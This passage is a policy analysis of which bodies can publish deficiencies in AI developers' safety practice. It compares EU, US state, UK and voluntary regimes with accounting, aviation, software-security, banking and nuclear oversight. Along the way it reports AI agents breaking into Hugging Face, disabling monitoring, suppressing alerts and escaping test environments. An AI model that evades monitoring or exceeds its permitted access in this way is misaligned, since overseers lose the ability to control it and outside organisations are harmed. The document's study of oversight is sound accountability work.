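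A company that refuses access or breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than half an hour of that company's revenue.

The Commission would still need a reason to ask about the unmonitored agents. Its evaluation power covers models, so it would probably discover the gap by requesting monitoring records. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so agents built on a model used only inside the company could fall outside it.

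Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

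Article 90 does not make alerts public, so if the Commission took no action, the public might never know that the panel had warned it. The panel's members must keep the information they obtain confidential, and the Act gives them no right to publish an alert that the Commission ignores. A rule requiring the Commission to state each year how many alerts it had received and how many had led to an investigation could change this without exposing any secrets.

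Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep certain information confidential, including trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. But the article refers to an exception in EU trade secrets law for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, and it does not make a company's violation confidential just because the company would prefer it to be. The Commission could probably announce that a company had broken the rules and publish the decision with the company's secrets removed.

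It is less certain that the Commission would publish its fines on providers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, but the AI Act has no equally explicit rule for these fines. A company could therefore contest publication as well as the finding. Even if it lost, it might delay publication until a newer model had replaced the one at issue.

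### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. A company may skip external testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search that includes a public call lasting 20 business days.

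The company sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, along with any available reports from the evaluators. The Code allows for existing confidentiality obligations and for the evaluators' control over publishing their own findings. The company has to publish only a summary of its report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the government may again learn much more than the public.

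Once a model is released, the Code comes closer to giving evaluators a right to publish. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and not to sue them over their tests or published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules of conduct. A company can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. The evaluator can then publish even if the company objects.

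This is the kind of safe harbour that outside researchers have asked for, with a fixed remedy period. But like other flaw reports, the evaluators' findings would not reveal unmonitored agents inside the company. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must comply with the AI Act in some other way.

### The United Kingdom and the White House accord rely on consent

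The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, often before release. It is not a regulator. No statute lets it demand a model, so developers give it access by agreement. It also cannot stop a release, and it has always said that companies remain responsible for the safety of their products.

In 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. That May it published tests of five models under colour code names, so readers could learn that safeguards in general were easy to defeat but not which companies' models had been tested. Later that year it named the companies when it and its American counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

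Naming the model made the results far more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust it. But it did not make the institute an accountability body, because a company that disliked having its models named could stop sharing them. Public funding protects the institute from financial pressure. The institute mostly tests models and their safeguards, so it would have little opportunity to find that 5% of a company's agents were running without monitoring.

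The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker because no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The six technology companies that signed it promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

| Question | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Who examines the company? | An external auditor |
| Can the auditor compel access? | No |
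| Who receives the findings? | No outside recipient with a legal right to them |
| Who can publish them? | The company, or the auditor if their contract allows it |
| What follows from a deficiency? | No legal penalty |

The accord may still be useful. It could lead a company to hire an auditor it would otherwise have avoided, and if the company breaks its public promise, critics can cite the specific commitment it broke. If the company makes false statements about keeping the promise, a state might sue it under ordinary law on deceptive business practices, though the power to sue would come from the state's law rather than the accord.

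### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and related conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both laws apply to businesses in general. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have left states free to enforce such general laws, so even a federal ban on new state rules for AI developers might not have prevented a suit like this.

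The complaint shows how an official can publish information a company gave in private. It alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. OpenAI had no right to block the 31-page filing or redact it in advance. Newspapers around the world reported the figure within a day.

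AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the incidents and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean 80 attacks of similar gravity. An attorney general writes a complaint to win a case, whereas an outside reviewer would ideally have sorted the incidents by severity before publishing a total.

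The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an allegation that closely resembles the example of the unmonitored agents. Bonta wrote that OpenAI itself had reported in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The deficiency was therefore already public, but the lawsuit sought consequences for it.

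The complaint mixes facts that OpenAI has disclosed with accusations that it has not accepted and that no court has decided.

| Statement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement and later investigations | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| Internal agents could disable monitoring | A report by OpenAI, as the complaint describes it | OpenAI's own finding |
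| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Information from OpenAI, as the complaint describes it | Severity of most cases unclear |
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | The Attorney General | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | The Attorney General | Allegation |
| OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance | The Attorney General | Legal claim that a court must decide |

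Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court can judge that claim, but the investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, so it might learn why OpenAI restarted its experiments in July and who approved the decision.

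OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems, but other companies' failures would not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also said it takes the problem seriously, but that does not answer the more specific claim that it knew its safeguards were inadequate.

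The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, each would owe $2.5 billion. The size of the penalty could therefore depend more on how the court counts violations than on how bad the safeguards were.

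Litigation is a poor substitute for regular inspection. Bonta sued four months after a major attack that another company had already made public. A judgment could take years, the court may seal some of the evidence, and a settlement could end the case without any finding that OpenAI did wrong. Using a company's own reports against it may also discourage other companies from publishing theirs, unless the law requires them to.

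### Which regimes create an accountability body

Most of the laws and proposals do not create an accountability body, even when they make an audit compulsory.

| Regime | Status at the end of November 2026 | Who can publish over the company's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Nobody in the audit process |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue |
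| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody routinely; the state can sue |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill under revision | The Secretary of Commerce, when issuing a final emergency order |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Probably the Commission, within its duty of confidentiality |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Some outside evaluators, on tests of released models |
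| UK AI Security Institute | Operates by agreement | Nobody with guaranteed access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract allows it |
| California's general business law | In force | The Attorney General, as allegations; a court, as findings |

Illinois requires publication of an audit, which is better than a report that only the board reads. But the auditor doesn't control the published text, and a company that abused its right to redact could be hard to catch. The auditor is therefore not an accountability body. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be better placed because the government would have their full findings, but the verifiers couldn't publish them either.

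The Commission is the strongest candidate among regulators. It clearly meets Bovens' definition of an accountability forum, and it can probably publish a violation over the company's objection, though it has not yet made a practice of doing so. The scientific panel may be quicker to recognise a new danger, but it can only alert the Commission.

California's Attorney General has already published a complaint alleging deficiencies in OpenAI's safety practice, and OpenAI could not remove those allegations. But he does not examine every developer each year, and his allegations are not findings. A company that doesn't monitor its agents and has had no public incident is more likely to be examined by an auditor who can't publish the lack of monitoring than by an official who can.

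## Bodies in other industries that report deficiencies

Outside bodies in other industries have examined companies for decades, and some routinely publish findings that the companies dislike. The US audit regulator, American crash investigators, the auditors of English councils and software security researchers have some power to publish such findings. Bank examiners and the nuclear industry's own inspectors also find many deficiencies but keep most of them confidential.

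### Audit firms can keep criticism private by acting on it

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. A firm must register with the PCAOB to do this work, and it can lose its registration if it refuses an inspection. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), the board inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies. Inspectors review some of the firm's audits and examine its quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors, but they do not try to find every deficiency.

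The inspectors' report has two parts. Part I describes faults in particular audits without naming the audited companies, and the PCAOB publishes it immediately. Part II criticises the firm's quality controls and stays private at first. The PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the firm has 12 months to address these criticisms to the Board's satisfaction, and that the Board publishes them if the firm does not.

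Under the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*, a firm must show "substantial, good faith progress" towards the relevant objectives within the year, but it doesn't have to finish fixing its problems by then. This is reasonable, since changing how thousands of auditors work can take longer than a year. But the public can't distinguish a firm that has solved its problems from one that has made substantial progress, or from one that had no problems.

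In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of quality controls at Deloitte, a very large firm, from a report it had issued in May 2008. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* says that the Board will publish if a firm has not taken sufficiently meaningful steps within the 12-month remedy period, so later fixes do not prevent publication. The public still waited 41 months for the Deloitte criticisms, 29 of them after that period had ended. A deadline for the company is of limited use to readers unless the body also has a deadline for publishing.

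The Board has since added a section disclosing additional types of deficiency to its reports on the six largest firms. A Board member described the change in a PCAOB speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, and thought other early decisions about the reports' contents were also worth revisiting.

Monitoring AI agents is more like a quality control than a single audit. If a developer failed to monitor 5% of its agents, a body with the PCAOB's rules would tell the company privately. The company would start monitoring those agents within a year, and the public would probably never hear about the gap. The prospect of secrecy gives the company a strong reason to fix the gap, but if it had publicly claimed to monitor every agent, the public wouldn't learn that the claim was false.

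### Software flaws become public on a fixed date

Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014, looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It doesn't need permission from the vendors, because its researchers can study the products themselves. When they find a flaw, they send the vendor a technical description and a notice that they will publish it. If users can get a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

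| When the vendor releases a fix | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 |
| Not within 90 days | Day 90 |

A vendor that meets the deadline therefore gains at most 30 extra days of secrecy. Those days give users time to install the update, which can take weeks in a complicated corporate network, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). Under the PCAOB's rule, by contrast, the criticism stays private permanently if the firm fixes the problem.

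In January 2015, Project Zero held to its deadline and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Users would probably have been safer if Google had agreed. But a researcher who gives one vendor two extra days will find it harder to refuse the next vendor two weeks. Google soon addressed this by adding a short grace period to its rules. By Project Zero's own count, vendors now nearly always meet the deadline. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* reports the figure as 97.7%.

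In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces each report within about a week of sending it, naming the vendor and product and giving the date of the report and its deadline. Willis (2025), who works at Project Zero, hopes the early announcement will shorten the time between one vendor sending a patch to another and users being able to install it. The security expert Bruce Schneier has mixed feelings about the change (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The announcement might show attackers where to look, though it gives them no technical details.

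A similar notice would make it much harder for AI companies to leave an assessment silently. If METR had announced the participants in its Frontier Risk Report and a publication date at the start, readers would have noticed if a company was missing from the published report. The notice would not need to contain any secrets.

Like other outside researchers, Project Zero can't see what happens inside a company. But it benefits from software flaws being easy to prove, since the vendor can run the researchers' demonstration and see the software fail. By contrast, two competent people might disagree about whether gaps in the same monitoring records matter.

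### English councils must publish their auditors' criticism

Accounting firms audit England's councils and other local public bodies. A separate company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), chooses the firm for most of these bodies, so a council that dislikes its auditor usually can't replace it. Auditors have a legal right to documents and explanations.

Under the *Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014*, an auditor must consider whether to make a "public interest report" on any matter that comes to their notice during the audit, even if it doesn't involve an error in the accounts. PSAA's *Auditor responsibilities* describes the threshold as a "significant matter", which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. Auditors must take into account the National Audit Office's *Auditor Guidance Note 4 (AGN 04) Auditors’ Additional Powers and Duties* (2024), but they still decide whether to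 report.

Once an auditor makes such a report, the council must publish it as soon as practicable, along with a notice identifying its subject. It must also send a copy to each of its members and hold a meeting to consider the report, normally within a month. The council gets no period to fix the deficiencies before publication and cannot veto it.

City of York Council's *Public Interest Reports*, a page on the council's website, presents its external auditor's report and explains the auditor's powers. In Croydon, a London borough, the auditor Grant Thornton issued a public interest report in October 2020 criticising the council for failing to deal with its deteriorating finances. The following month, the council's finance chief formally warned that it could not balance its budget. An earlier report might have been more useful, but this one meant residents did not have to rely on the council's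 own account of what had gone wrong.

An auditor can't make a council follow its advice. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, auditors worry that the people who run local bodies don't take reported issues seriously enough. ICAEW also notes that auditors now do a narrower range of work than under the previous regime. An auditor with a strong right to publish can still miss problems outside that range.

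For AI, the English arrangement is valuable mainly because it gives an ordinary hired auditor the power to publish. Illinois will require AI developers to publish their auditors' reports, but the company can redact them and the auditor has no right to object in public. The English auditor's duty to consider reporting publicly also covers problems found by accident. If an AI auditor with the same duty was checking how a company stores its models and learned that 5% of its agents were unmonitored, the auditor would have to consider telling the public. An auditor under an ordinary contract could omit the finding because it was outside the agreed scope.

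### Crash investigators can publish but cannot order repairs

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish the facts and the probable cause, not to decide who is liable. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. It is independent of the Department of Transportation and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation (NTSB, 2024). By law it must investigate every civil aviation accident, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, so it doesn't need an invitation from the airline or the manufacturer.

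Still, the NTSB relies heavily on the companies involved, because they know their own equipment best. It can invite them to take part as "parties", which the NTSB calls a privilege that confers no rights. Companies must send technical staff and can't send lawyers. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the work then proceeds:

1. Specialists from the parties work in groups under NTSB investigators and help to collect evidence.
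2. Each group's chairman writes a factual report, and the parties check it for accuracy.
3. The parties can propose their own findings and recommendations, which the NTSB makes public.
4. NTSB staff analyse the evidence and write the report without the parties.
5. The five members debate the report at a public meeting.

The members vote on the cause, the recommendations and any changes to the staff's draft. A company can argue for a more favorable conclusion, but readers can see its arguments and compare them with the final report. By contrast, when OpenAI commented on METR's draft about the Hugging Face attack, readers learned that METR had changed some of the emphasis and tone, but not what OpenAI had asked for.

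In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Boeing, which had built the plane, became a party to the NTSB's investigation. When Boeing gave journalists details that the NTSB had not released, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information. By contrast, OpenAI controlled the evidence in METR's work there.

The NTSB also criticised the regulator, the FAA. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* recounts that the report on the Alaska Airlines accident listed the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance" as a contributing factor. After a helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in 2025, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. An investigator inside the FAA would have found these conclusions much harder to publish. A regulator that had approved an AI developer's safeguards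 would face the same difficulty if it had to investigate why they failed.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, so it tracks the responses. Progressive Railroading lists status labels such as "Open-Acceptable Response" and "Open-Unacceptable Response", and reports that the NTSB expects action within three to five years. After that, it normally closes the recommendation as unacceptable unless it sees progress or considers the issue nationally important. Public tracking would suit AI well, but that schedule would be too slow, because a developer with one major release every 110 days would put out between 10 and 17 models in three to five years.

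Formal independence hasn't ended pressure from companies. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described concerns that industry lobbied NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings, and that the agency depended too much on experts from the organisations involved. A body investigating AI companies would probably have the same problem, perhaps worse, because few people understand the most advanced systems and many of them work for the companies.

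Under the statute published on govinfo, the NTSB must give the FBI priority if the US Attorney General concludes that someone may have caused an accident deliberately. When AI agents break into another company's systems, it looks like a crime even if no person intended it. An AI investigation board would need a clear rule for such cases, or it might have to step aside from the investigations where it would be most useful.

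### Bank examiners have more power and publish less

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. According to Clubic, it reasoned that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside to spot dangerous risks in time. Anthropic admitted the parallel was imperfect.

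Bank supervision is a good comparison for the access Amodei's proposed evaluators would have, but a weaker one for their powers. Examiners at the largest US banks are there all year and can see internal systems and speak to staff. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank regulators can also order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it (summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report.

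Hill therefore doubts that such evaluators would achieve much. She thinks they would look a lot like an internal compliance department if an AI company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. The comparison fits an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish well, but it is less fair to METR's team at Anthropic, which can publish findings that might lead a regulator, a court or a customer to act.

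Bank examiners generally can't publish the deficiencies they find. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, normally keeps examination reports and supervisory letters confidential, and banks need its approval to disclose them, with some exceptions. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many other banks, has similar rules covering examination reports and supervisory assessments, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Formal enforcement actions, however, are made public, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*.

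Most problems never reach that stage. Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) describes how examiners handle a new lending programme with weak controls. They may start with a "supervisory observation", which the bank can deal with in its own way. If the bank does too little, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which starts a formal correction process. Neither step is public. If an AI developer had examiners like these, they could order it to monitor the 5% of its agents it had left out, and its customers might never know about the gap.

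Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows a drawback of this secrecy. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but depositors learned this only afterwards, from the Federal Reserve's review. Earlier publication might have made them more careful, or it might just have made them withdraw their money sooner.

Fear of a bank run is one of the OCC's main reasons for secrecy. In a proposed rule, the OCC (2026) warns that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers and investors and damage a bank's financial condition. This reason is much weaker for AI, because losing customers over a critical report would reduce a developer's revenue but would not directly make its models more dangerous.

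The same document concedes that the current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and make it harder for the public to hold the OCC itself accountable. Open Banker complains more bluntly that bank supervisors "almost never have to show their work". However, the OCC's proposal would mostly let banks share findings with business partners, for example when negotiating a merger, and would do little for ordinary depositors.

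Hill also acknowledges that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, that critics often accuse supervisors of being too close to the banks, and that the cost favours large companies over small ones. Compulsory powers therefore do not remove the risks of embedding examiners in the companies they examine. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as a principle for legislation. A statute could give them the compulsory access that bank examiners have, but if lawmakers also copied the banks' confidentiality rules, evaluators would lose the right to publish, which METR already has at Anthropic.

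### Nuclear inspectors and the argument that secrecy produces candour

After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Teams that include experienced operators from other plants visit and judge performance against INPO's criteria. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that INPO has no legal authority over the companies. INPO relies on the companies to confirm in writing that they have corrected problems or will do so.

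The companies have strong reasons to cooperate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that they all suffer if one of them has an accident. US law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. The blogger Jack Devanney adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. The NRC (2019) withheld INPO documents from a member of the public who had requested them, after INPO confirmed that it considered them confidential commercial information.

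Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990) describes sworn statements from many nuclear professionals at the NRC and INPO, who said that confidentiality ensured "maximum candor" from INPO's sources. The NRC was convinced it would lose valuable information if the public could read the reports. The district court found this persuasive, and a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992.

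The argument is plausible, because an operator who nearly made a serious mistake is more likely to describe it to another operator than to a newspaper, and a reviewer can write more bluntly if lawyers won't study every sentence. The OCC likewise says that fear of disclosure would discourage banks from sharing information and examiners from giving meaningful criticism. Confidentiality may also have helped METR, since companies privately told it about incidents for its Frontier Risk Report.

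But candour is useful only if the company fixes what staff reveal. In an invented example, a company has 100 deficiencies. If the review is confidential, staff reveal 90 of them and the company fixes 60% of those, or 54. If the results will be public, staff reveal only 60, but the company fixes 95% of those, or 57. Publication then leads to slightly more repairs. If staff revealed only 50, the company would fix about 48, and confidentiality would lead to more repairs. So people who agree that publication makes staff less frank can still disagree about whether it makes a company safer.

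They can also disagree about whom the review is for. Even if keeping a review secret leads to more repairs, customers and legislators can't use it to decide which company to trust.

The evidence for the candour argument is also weak, because most of it comes from people who benefit from confidentiality or work with it every day. They may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check. Outsiders had one good opportunity when Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports Public Citizen's conclusion that the NRC had failed to address issues raised in all eight areas that INPO evaluated.

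Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, so it was not neutral. Its comparison supports both sides of the debate over secrecy. INPO's reviewers had apparently been frank, as defenders of secrecy would expect, but much of what they found was missing from the assessments that people living near the plants could read. The GAO found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports, so the regulator may not have been making full use of the reviewers' frank findings either.

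Confidential review is easier to accept when a public regulator also does its own inspections. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI developers, so the public would have little to rely on besides a confidential AI version of INPO.

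Laws can encourage candour without hiding the findings. US law prevents people from using the NTSB's final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a company can help investigators without the final report being used against it in those suits. An AI law could protect reports in the same way, or let reviewers publish a deficiency while withholding the names of the staff who revealed it. California's suit against OpenAI uses the company's own incident reports against it, which shows why companies might want such protection. The protection would have to leave regulators free to act, however, or a company could escape any penalty by admitting a deficiency first.

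### The six models compared

| | Source of authority | Access | Who decides on publication | Remedy period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Statute | Compulsory | The PCAOB, but it must keep criticism of quality controls private if the firm acts on it | 12 months for quality controls; none for faults in audits | Publicity; fines or loss of registration for violations |
| NTSB | Statute | Compulsory, after an accident | The NTSB | None before publication; three to five years to act on recommendations | Recommendations that nobody has to follow |
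| English local auditors | Statute | Compulsory | The auditor; the council must then publish | None | The council must consider the report at a meeting |
| Project Zero | Its own policy | Products that outsiders can study | Project Zero | 90 days, and up to 30 more after a timely fix | Publicity; customers may press for a fix |
| US bank examiners | Statute | Compulsory, and continuous at large banks | The regulator, which generally keeps findings confidential | Varies with the problem | Orders, limits on growth, closure |
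| INPO | Agreement among plant owners | Visits that members accept | INPO and its members, who generally keep findings confidential | Varies with the problem | Pressure from other members; possible loss of insurance |

### What could carry over to AI developers

Fixed deadlines would be easy to adopt because they require no agreement about what good safety practice is. Twelve months would be too long, since a developer might release about three major models in that time. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would usually pass before the next release. A reviewer could give a company 90 days to start monitoring its unmonitored agents, then publish both the gap and the fix, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

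Under the PCAOB's rule, a criticism stays private if the firm fixes the problem. A similar rule for AI companies would work better for weak procedures than for misleading public claims, because no later fix can make an earlier statement true. A reviewer who finds a misleading claim might wait until it is safe to publish the finding, but shouldn't agree never to publish it.

AI reviewers could also easily adopt the NTSB's way of handling companies' comments. They could ask the developer to check the facts, write the analysis without the developer's input, and publish its objections next to the conclusions. They could also track how companies respond to their recommendations. METR could do both under a contract, without a new law.

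The PCAOB's inspections are harder to copy because they depend on detailed standards. Its inspectors can cite the particular rule an audit firm broke, and the firm knows what it must do to satisfy them. AI has few such rules, and reasonable experts could disagree about how much of an agent's activity a company should monitor or how quickly someone should respond to an alert. An inspector who could stop an activity, as bank examiners can, would need detailed standards even more, because an order based on one expert's opinion would be hard to defend.

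A company's own commitments could be a starting point, because a reviewer doesn't need an industry standard to report a broken promise. But companies could respond by promising less, so a regime based on commitments would eventually need minimum standards. In the meantime, the English auditors' "public interest" test could help, because it lets an auditor report something serious even if no specific rule forbids it. Companies would fairly complain, though, that they couldn't predict what an auditor would consider serious.

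INPO also works because nuclear plant owners are all harmed by one another's disasters and rarely compete for the same customers, so they can let one another's engineers inspect their plants. AI companies mostly lack these conditions. They compete fiercely and would worry about losing trade secrets to a visiting team from another lab. A serious AI accident might turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, but until then each may hope that only the company responsible would suffer.

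The NTSB's model depends on accidents that outsiders can see. An airline can't hide a crash, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its agents escaped a test environment. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had damaged only OpenAI's systems, an AI version of the NTSB might not have known there was an incident to investigate. The incident reports that California and New York require could alert it to some cases, but only those the company detects and reports. Incidents involving unmonitored agents are among the least likely to be reported.

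## Who should hold the authority to publish

A legislature could give the authority to publish deficiencies to an AI version of the NTSB (which could investigate but not punish), a regulator, or licensed private auditors. Independent nonprofits can negotiate for that authority, and a company can create and endow a body to judge the company's conduct. The table compares these five options in their usual form, though a well-drafted law or contract could improve any of them.

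| | Independence | Expertise | Access | Legal protection | Who can correct its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Needs no money from companies; politicians appoint its leaders | Competes with AI companies for scarce staff | Compulsory | Strong | Courts and the legislature |
| Statutory investigator | As for a regulator, but has no earlier approvals to defend | Borrows specialists, often from the companies | Compulsory, usually after an incident | Strong | Mostly the investigator itself |
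| Licensed private auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can charge enough to hire specialists | By contract, unless a law guarantees it | Depends on the contract or law | The licensing body and courts |
| Independent nonprofits | Can refuse fees, but need donors and access | High in a few organisations | By consent | Weak | Critics, other evaluators and courts |
| Body endowed by the company | Depends on the company's money and rules | Depends on whom it appoints | Whatever the company grants | Depends on its founding terms | The body itself; the company, if it can change the terms |

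### Government bodies

A regulator can demand evidence from an unwilling company, but its leaders may face pressure from the politicians who appoint them. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, describes a worrying precedent. After Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, resisted the US government's use of the company's models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense classified the company as a "supply chain risk". Some commentators saw this as political retaliation.

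A government with the power to publish deficiencies could use it to punish a company it disliked. Nearly every developer has some deficiencies, so the government could do this without publishing anything false, by examining that company more often than its competitors.

The agency could also protect a company it liked by not examining it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies to their own devices. An agency whose head answers to a president with that view might publish very little. The public would find this harder to notice than an unfair accusation, which the accused company would dispute. A law could reduce both dangers by giving the agency's leaders fixed terms and requiring it to examine every large developer on a published timetable,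 so that readers would notice a missing report.

A separate investigator can't impose penalties, so companies have less reason to dispute every sentence of its reports. But the lack of penalties can also make its mistakes harder to correct. A company can appeal a regulator's fine in court, whereas a court may have nothing to overturn if a report imposes no duty. The NTSB lets the parties ask it to reconsider, so it judges its own mistakes.

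Both kinds of government body would struggle to find staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A government can contract outside organisations for some of this expertise instead of building all of it in-house. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

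### Licensed auditors and nonprofits

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough technical skill, capacity and agility. Fortune (2026) makes a related case for the FRONTIER Act, which it argues would create a market for verification and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field of their own. Most of the relevant experts now work for the developers.

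Licensing also makes clear who corrects a bad examiner. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. It would have to penalize unfair criticism as well as leniency, or auditors would learn that only leniency is risky.

Nonprofits such as METR have no licence that could be revoked. Other researchers can criticise their work but can't check evidence that an AI company has redacted. Nonprofits also lack bargaining power. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four, according to its disclosure, quoted by NPR. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" and wants legal mandates to change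 this.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. According to a founding member, Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board, which now has 21, recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The founding member, who is not a neutral judge, says this hasn't compromised the Board's independence.

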